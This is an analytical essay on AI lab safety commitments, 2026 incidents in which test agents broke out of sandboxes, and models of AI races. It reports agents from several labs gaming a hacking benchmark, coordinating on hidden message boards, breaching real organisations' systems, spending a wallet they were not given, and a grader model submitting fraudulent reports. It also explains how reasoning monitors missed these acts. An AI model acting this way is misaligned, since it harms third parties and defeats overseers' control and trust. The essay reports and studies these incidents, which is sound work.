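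Another test will be the channel for reporting AI incidents that came out of the Trump–Xi summit in September 2026. Thorbecke is sceptical because China declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute, and because such a channel operates only after something has gone wrong. If Beijing used the channel to report an accident at a Chinese lab, that would mean more than the channel's existence.

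The most convincing evidence would be the government refusing to allow a release, because it would be giving up something it wants. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and several major products came out after the rules took effect that August. But those rules date from when political content was the main concern, so the delay shows that the state can stop a launch but does not show that it would do so to prevent a loss of control. CNA gives no example of regulators blocking a model for that reason. The strongest Chinese models are now close to the frontier, and anyone can download some of them, so regulators would have to act before release.

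## Have Western labs kept their safety commitments?

Western labs have kept some of their safety commitments, met others late and rewritten several before they took effect. Of the six best-known commitments, only OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research was clearly broken, though critics often describe the late and rewritten ones as broken too.

| Case | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
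| OpenAI's 20% of computing power (2023) | The safety team reportedly got far less, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year | Promise broken |
| OpenAI's tests before release (2025) | Testers reportedly got days where they once had months | Testing shortened |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Google published it about three weeks after the model | Promise met late |
| xAI's framework and Grok 4 report (2025) | xAI published both months or weeks after they were due | Promise met late |
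| OpenAI's required safeguards (2025) | OpenAI may now lower them if a rival releases a risky model | Promise rewritten before it applied |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (2026) | Anthropic now promises to pause only under certain conditions | Promise rewritten before it applied |

### OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team on which Aschenbrenner later worked. OpenAI gave itself four years to learn how to control AI much smarter than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem.

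*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team promised this computing power never got close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team who spoke to Fortune. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and allotted the team far less. The team could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, ten months after announcing it.

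The wording of the pledge let OpenAI interpret it in several ways. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% of the total every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the last year. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become easier to keep as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, the promised amount would fall from 20% of the total to 2%. OpenAI also wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", and it could argue that their work should count toward the pledge.

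Even so, this looks like a broken promise. OpenAI could have disproved the claim by publishing what it had spent, but it didn't respond to Fortune's questions. The sources were anonymous, which weakens the claim, but Leike complained under his own name that his team had been "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and described a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That might justify changing the research programme, but it doesn't explain why managers refused the team chips while the programme was still running.

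The case is also relevant to the claim that a lead gives developers room to work on safety. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months before it made the pledge, and few people doubted that it was ahead, but it reportedly didn't provide the computing power it had promised.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut the time for safety tests. Its sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested models for it, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). They said they had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months testers had for GPT-4. A person who tested o3, which OpenAI was about to release, said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology "was less important",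 according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

OpenAI replied that it still gave priority to safety and used automated tools and tests of nearly finished models. Automation is a fair answer for tests that a computer can run and score, which may take hours instead of weeks, but a weaker one for exploratory work, in which testers look for abilities that nobody thought to write a test for. Testing a nearly finished model also saves time, but further training can change how the released version behaves. More worryingly, City AM reports that some researchers inside OpenAI thought the company no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons.

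OpenAI broke no specific promise here, because its 2023 commitment to the White House to test models before release set no minimum testing time. A company can therefore keep its commitments even as they provide less protection. The number of days spent on testing is also only a rough measure of its quality. Outsiders would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped or shortened to judge how much the change mattered.

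### Late reports

Google was one of the first seven companies to make the White House commitments, which included publishing a safety report for every significant new model. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish documentation once the model was generally available. It published a short report about three weeks later. But members of the public were already using the model, so calling it experimental did little to reduce the risk.

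xAI's delays were longer. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then. It said it would finish within three months and took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4, on July 9, without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside could see the results until xAI published a system card and its final framework on August 20.

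A late report loses much of its value because outsiders can't use it to object before the release, though the delay isn't evidence that the company skipped the tests. Six weeks is also a long time when companies replace their best models every few months.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, in the same month as the Financial Times report. The new version allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

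The clause makes some sense, because blocking a dangerous request achieves less if the person can make the same request to another company's model. But a second unguarded model still adds risk if it is more capable than the first, or if its failures are independent of the first one's, as in the earlier example of theft. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the exception was justified, at a time when using it would help the company compete.

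Anthropic already had a similar clause. The first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the second version went further in October 2024. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

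### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The original 2023 policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels. If a model crossed a threshold, for example by becoming able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards ready. Otherwise, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

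The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and dropped that pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes keeping its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. The second includes many of the stronger measures, such as security at about RAND's fourth level, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

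Anthropic's main reason is a version of the safer-hands argument applied to companies. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

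Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, and hoped this would persuade governments and competitors to act. But the biology tests were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick ones, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter either, and stronger models were available before such studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also thought it might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements at the higher levels, citing RAND's report on securing model weights.

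These are serious reasons, but they support different conclusions. Ambiguous tests are a reason to change the thresholds, but they don't show that a company should continue when it can't rule out a catastrophe. They could equally be a reason for more caution. Only the claim about competitors supports dropping the pause, and that claim depends on Anthropic being safer than whoever would overtake it.

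### What remains of the pledge

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then match their protections before going ahead.

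The first promise resembles the "buffer" that Amodei wants democracies to use for safety work, but a lead over China wouldn't be enough to trigger it. If American labs were two years ahead of Chinese ones but OpenAI were three months behind Anthropic, Anthropic would have no obligation to wait. The second promise lapses if a single competitor is careless. Neither promise would apply if several labs were close together and one was as poorly prepared as xAI appears to be, which is much like the situation today. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and it did pause some higher-risk training that summer, but this freedom doesn't oblige it to pause.

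Anthropic removed one safety obligation just as it was about to become relevant. Its old policy required the company to make an "affirmative case" once a model could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, explaining how it had reduced the risk from a model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident and the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Williams and Freund note that the company no longer promises an affirmative case at either level. Some of the same analysis will continue, since Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway and the new policy requires regular reports on overall risk.

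The security change matters even more for the safer-hands argument, which assumes that the safer developer can keep its model from being stolen. Anthropic now promises ambitious security research, but it doesn't promise to stop if Chinese spies could steal its models. According to Zvi, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, doesn't think Anthropic should slow down for that reason, even if its models could dramatically speed up AI research. That is the stage when Aschenbrenner most feared a theft.

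### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it had not had to pause for any model before it withdrew the pledge. On a strict reading, it changed its promise without breaking it. Karnofsky (2026) makes this point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens.

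Anthropic's employees helped create that impression. Zvi quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, who told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Hubinger replies that he was describing what the conditions were and never said they couldn't change. That distinction is fair, but the policy offers little protection if the company can change the conditions whenever it is close to triggering them.

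In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics said that people had relied on the promise, including in career decisions. Karnofsky said he was surprised by how few specific examples of this he had seen, and that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. In 2021 he had feared that competition would win out over caution by default, yet five years later he led the change that made Anthropic's caution depend on its competitors.

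Some of the sharpest critics agree with the decision itself. Habryka thinks the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should face consequences for having made the promise. Zvi credits the company for announcing the change before it needed to, rather than quietly changing the rules just before a release. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because they think Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that keeping the pledge while relying on the escape clause would have tempted it to understate the risk. They mainly worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

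### Better knowledge or convenience?

Companies often defend such changes by saying that they have learned something. Anthropic's changelog partly supports this. In 2024 the company extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It also downgraded an early threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive without human help, because it decided that this ability, at the level first specified, didn't justify the next set of safeguards. But it added thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research and, later, for AI that helps state weapons programmes. If the company had only wanted to lighten its obligations, it would have had little reason to add these.

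In 2024, Anthropic also published a list of its own lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and one set wasn't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. The lapses were small, and hardly anyone would know of them if the company hadn't looked for them and disclosed them.

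Anthropic made other revisions shortly before the original requirements would have applied. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. It dropped that promise on March 31, 2025, and in May it activated the third level, when the promise would have required it to have defined tests for the fourth. On May 14 it also narrowed the third level's security standard, which no longer required it to protect models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that a few employees capable of theft made little difference. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic was badly placed to judge whether the requirement was necessary because it was about to have to meet it.

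Testing has also grown in some ways. The blocking filters that Anthropic built to meet its third safety level didn't exist when it wrote the policy, and it says the policy led it to build them. Its new risk reports, due every three to six months, also cover models that it uses only internally if they could pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund say no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that the policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances. An April revision also let the trust that oversees the company request outside reviews.

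### What the audits measure

Individual cases are a poor guide to how often companies keep their word, because they attract attention when something has gone wrong. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the eight 2023 commitments, using a detailed rubric based on the commitments and the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half.

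The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem against the argument that governments should help keep these companies' models out of Chinese hands, because the audit measured disclosure. A company with excellent security that described none of it would also have scored zero, and there are good reasons to keep some details secret. The 16 also included companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which don't build frontier models and whose weights would interest a foreign intelligence service much less.

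Such audits also miss broken promises that are not on their checklists. OpenAI ranked first even though it had the clearest broken promise, its pledge of computing power to the Superalignment team. The audit did not count that pledge because it was not among the White House commitments.

Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that 11 companies had published safety frameworks since Anthropic's, making 12 in all. At least eight signatories had therefore missed the deadline for publishing one by more than a year. This count ignores the quality of the frameworks, so even a weak one like xAI's qualifies as a kept promise.

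### Absolute and comparative safety

The record of Western labs counts against one possible defense of Western leadership, that these labs will keep the risks of AI acceptably low. OpenAI and Anthropic now state in their policies that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do. In its old policy, Anthropic promised to keep risks below an acceptable level. Under the new one, it can release a model while publicly reporting that the overall risk is unacceptably high, if it thinks the benefits justify the release.

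The safer-hands argument requires only that Chinese labs would be worse, and the Western labs' record is weaker evidence against that claim. Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments but still had not published a framework in June 2026, ten months after xAI published its own. Counting broken promises would favor secretive companies, because a lab that has never promised to pause can't be caught breaking that promise. Critics could compare Anthropic's policy with its earlier commitments because the company had published every version with a list of the changes.

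But publicity helped outsiders discover these failures more than fix them. Google and xAI published their missing reports after criticism, but OpenAI never restored the Superalignment team. For a time, OpenAI's contracts also made failures harder to discover. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticized it. After the news site Vox exposed the terms, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never enforced them, and that it would change them. Press coverage got a result in this case, but by then the agreements had probably kept some people quiet.

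This record also poses a problem for the claim that Western labs would be safer than Chinese ones. That claim is about how labs will behave when AI is far more powerful and rivals are close, so the direction of change matters as well as the present gap. Western labs have weakened their demanding promises about future models the most, namely those on dedicating a fifth of computing power to safety, pausing development, and securing models against states. They have mostly kept easier promises to publish frameworks and reports, though often late. If this continues, Western labs may remain more open than Chinese ones but differ less from them in what they would give up for safety.

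Keeping China behind wouldn't necessarily reverse the trend, because much of the pressure came from other Western companies. City AM describes OpenAI as racing against Google, Meta and xAI when it shortened its tests. Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause refers to any developer with weaker protections, wherever it is based. A law requiring every American lab to keep the same promises would remove part of that excuse. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Such rules would have covered xAI's delay, but Anthropic could still have rewritten its pledge.

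## What did the 2026 incidents show about Western labs' control of their agents?

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and the companies took weeks or months to notice some of the break-ins. Meta's and Google's agents also caused incidents. This is strong evidence that the leading labs couldn't reliably contain their own agents. It is much weaker evidence about how Western labs compare with Chinese labs on safety, because Chinese labs have made no equivalent disclosures.

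| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 10–13 | Hugging Face caught it and announced it on July 16; OpenAI took responsibility on July 21 |
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic contacted the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30 |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government heard of it in September |
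| OpenAI agent spends someone else's cryptocurrency | June 26 | OpenAI discovered it in September and published it in October |
| Gemini agents target Epoch AI's website | October 20 | Epoch AI noticed during the attack |

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8 OpenAI began running a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and separate from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that one agent had set up, and that about 700 then attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. About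 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against hacking switched off.

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the permitted route. Agents stuck on such tasks worked out the answers by other means within hours, but their written reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

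According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging system. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Of the agents that found the message board at the height of the attack, a few refused to take part, but most joined in, often while acknowledging in their reasoning that this was outside their task.

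OpenAI disclosed its part two days after a security alert led it to investigate, but it had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with an outage in early July didn't understand what the agents were doing, so OpenAI repaired the affected system and started testing again. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that a monitoring tool also raised an alarm on June 27. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI took the flagged activity for a normal part of the test.

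OpenAI already had software that searches a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run it on these tests, which gave hacking tasks to an unreleased model. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the attack. Even so, much of the failure was organisational, because OpenAI had a useful precaution and didn't use it.

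The attack was also a failure of training. OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had reinforced complex forms of cheating. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who explains that a scoring program that doesn't detect the cheating "pays out anyway", which makes cheating more likely next time. Better sandboxes might contain such a model, but they wouldn't remove its tendency to cheat.

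### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. Within two days, it found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the tests.

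The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One was at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions.

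Anthropic calls this closer to an "operational failure" than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the research model, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the system was real and carried on anyway. Mythos 5 also reasoned at first that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A lab that takes about three months to discover that its hacking tests are connected to the internet has a problem with control, even if its models do roughly what it asked.

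### Other labs and later discoveries

On August 6, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported Meta had admitted that during outside testing its agents had also gone beyond their limits. Britain's AI Security Institute found further unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its own tests. It hadn't told the models to avoid the internet, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says the researchers weren't sure when an agent had understood that its actions were real.

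Google's case came in October, when Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents to fetch the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them not to give up. The company said the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI, which runs the real benchmark, hasn't independently confirmed this. About 40 agents probed Epoch AI's website for passwords and answers, and some posed as its employees. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that agents later got back to the real site after the testers had moved the experiment to a copy. Trajectory Labs admitted failings in its procedures, including running experiments without consent. Its instructions made this kind of behaviour more likely, but people also give agents impossible tasks by accident, as OpenAI had in July.

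Outside researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki to exchange messages. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI then identified 18 more websites the agents had used between May and July. The Express Tribune (2026) described this activity as closer to spam than to hacking. More seriously, Transluce, an AI testing organisation, revealed in September that OpenAI agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*.

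By mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. In one that OpenAI rated "critical", an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and used the money to finish its task. OpenAI relies on AI models to grade other models and catch cheating, and on October 6 one of these graders tried to submit fraudulent reports.

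These lists are probably incomplete. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested the complaint, although the attorney general's office says OpenAI itself admitted to the figure of 80. On November 18 OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI thought the behaviour might come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

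### Can the leaders control what they build?

Critics think these cases refute the premise that the leading labs can control their models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls them "significant loss of control events". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that labs could no longer guarantee agents would stay inside their test environments. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reported that in November more than two dozen sources told Axios about tests in which unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models were difficult or at times impossible to control.

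OpenAI only partly lost control of its agents in the July attack, because it could still stop them and began shutting down the test runs on the day of its alert. But it could not stop activity it hadn't noticed, and the agents had been leaving each other messages since May 12. They used those ten weeks to cheat on a test, but a more capable model with worse aims could do irreversible harm in the same time.

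One defence of the labs is that those with the most capable models meet new problems first. This is plausible, since a weaker model couldn't have carried out the Hugging Face attack. But the same defence would apply to any leading lab, so it gives no reason to prefer a Western one. It also means that a lab that races ahead causes such accidents sooner, before anyone has learned to prevent them.

The defence would be stronger if the labs learned from their failures, and some evidence suggests that Anthropic has. In November it published results from Siren, a set of simulations that tempt an agent to leave its sandbox. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in 25.8% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and newer models in 0.6–1.6%. Anthropic's researchers credit extra training for the improvement. Recent models still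 accessed or looked for things outside the sandbox 21–32% of the time, but this fell to about 2% or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules. Anthropic designed the test and graded its own models, which may have detected that they were being tested.

Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. OpenAI's claim that it would now catch an attack like July's depends heavily on reading that reasoning. If models become harder to read as they become more capable, this precaution will work less well on the models that most need it.

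Defenders also say that several of the failures were badly configured tests, run without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model could reduce its tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about the danger to ordinary customers than about the stage that matters to the safer-hands argument, when a lab privately uses a model well ahead of anything it has released. But METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports.

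### Disclosure as a safety practice

The most persuasive defence is that Western labs published their failures and let outsiders investigate. Anthropic found its breaches because OpenAI had disclosed its own, and three organisations then learned, or could have learned, that they had been hacked. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and access to nine of its researchers. The investigators, whom OpenAI didn't pay, called this an excellent precedent.

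But OpenAI decided how far the investigation went. The agreed questions excluded whether its safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators spent six days at the company and couldn't run that model themselves. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They warned that they couldn't rule out deception by the model.

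In November OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and a fourth organisation access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material. This is more scrutiny than a company would accept if it cared only about its image. But OpenAI still chooses what outsiders see, and several of the 2026 cases became public because victims or independent researchers found them first.

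### The missing Chinese record

No Chinese lab has published anything like OpenAI's list. Chinese agents may cause fewer incidents, or they may be too weak to break out of a test. Kimi K3's results in the British and American hacking tests make weakness a plausible explanation for mid-2026. Chinese labs may also have incidents and not report them, which would fit how few safety tests they publish.

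Labs may also not know about their own incidents. Anthropic would have missed its cases if it hadn't searched its records, and the victims it contacted hadn't noticed anything. If a lab had 80 incidents, detected one in ten and published a third of those, the public would hear of two or three. Counting disclosures therefore makes the labs that search hardest and publish most seem the most dangerous, just as counting broken promises does.

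Most of what is known about Chinese agents comes from outsiders. One source is Frontier Security's disputed report on Kimi K3. Another is Cohere, a Canadian AI company, which said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and one attempted upload is far less serious than the July attack, but these reports make it unlikely that Chinese labs have avoided the problem entirely. Thorbecke argues in the Korea Times column that worse cases will probably happen eventually, since Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents.

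NDTV reports that Hugging Face investigated the July attack with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because restricted American models were less useful. That is not evidence of how well Z.ai controls its agents.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving Chinese and American agents the same tempting tasks in the same sandbox. Open weights make this easier for many Chinese models. This would compare the models' behaviour, but it couldn't show how quickly DeepSeek or Alibaba would notice an agent that had escaped inside the company's own data centre.

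## Does racing to stay ahead use up the safety advantage?

Racing uses up the safety advantage when haste adds more danger than it removes by making the safer developer more likely to win. This can easily happen, because raising that developer's chance of winning reduces the danger only in proportion to how much safer it is than its rival, while haste makes AI more dangerous whoever wins. The case for slowing China down, for example with chip controls, is therefore stronger than the case for speeding up American labs.

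### Having a lead and racing for one

*Situational Awareness* argues that a lead of one to two years would leave time for safety work, while a lead of one to two months would leave none. Anthropic likewise fears that a close race would discourage precautions. Both claims are about the benefits of having a lead, and they leave open whether trying to get one is safe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if it acts mainly to speed up its own AI development so that it reaches AGI before others. Such a country has reason to slow its competitors and to avoid rules that would slow its own labs. Scrapping safety rules makes American AI riskier, but restricting China's access to chips doesn't, and may even take some pressure off American labs. Most of what Anthropic recommends in its "2028" paper is meant to slow China, though it also wants democracies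 to adopt AI faster.

### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can go faster by giving up safety. They used these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which each team draws at random between 0 and µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- s is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
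- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (nobody minds who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

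When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, ∆. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − ∆, which would then be its chance of success and so its payoff. If it accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader can be only as careful as it can afford to be without tempting the second team to overtake, so the two payoffs must be equal:

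s − ∆ = s(1 − e), which gives s = ∆/e

With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. If it is 0.6 ahead, the risk falls to 40%. The model therefore supports Aschenbrenner's belief that a larger lead makes the leader more careful.

But it gives less support to racing for that lead, because the teams get their capabilities by luck and can't increase them by working faster. It also gives no reason to expect American teams to be safer than Chinese ones, since every team follows the same formula. A Chinese team with a lead of 0.6 would be exactly as careful as an American team with the same lead.

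Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas with µ = 1.

| | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, teams have a reason to gamble when they learn that they are weak or that they are close together, so even accurate news that Chinese labs are close behind could make American labs less careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) qualify this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They find that the race is usually safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because some discover that they are far apart and compete less.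 The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small advantage in performance greatly improves the odds of victory, and this is roughly what Aschenbrenner expects of superintelligence. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, warns that overestimating a rival can also raise the risk, so exaggerating China's progress to win support for American labs could make the race more dangerous.

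### When the laggard gambles

A lead can also make the race more dangerous by making the rival desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either deploy a new technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the model, the most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning, but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both.

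If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so the lead keeps both safer. But a capable laggard that is very hostile to the leader will gamble on a version it doesn't understand, and the risk to both states falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those who are neck and neck won't risk disqualification, but a runner slightly behind may cut a corner because there is no other way to win.

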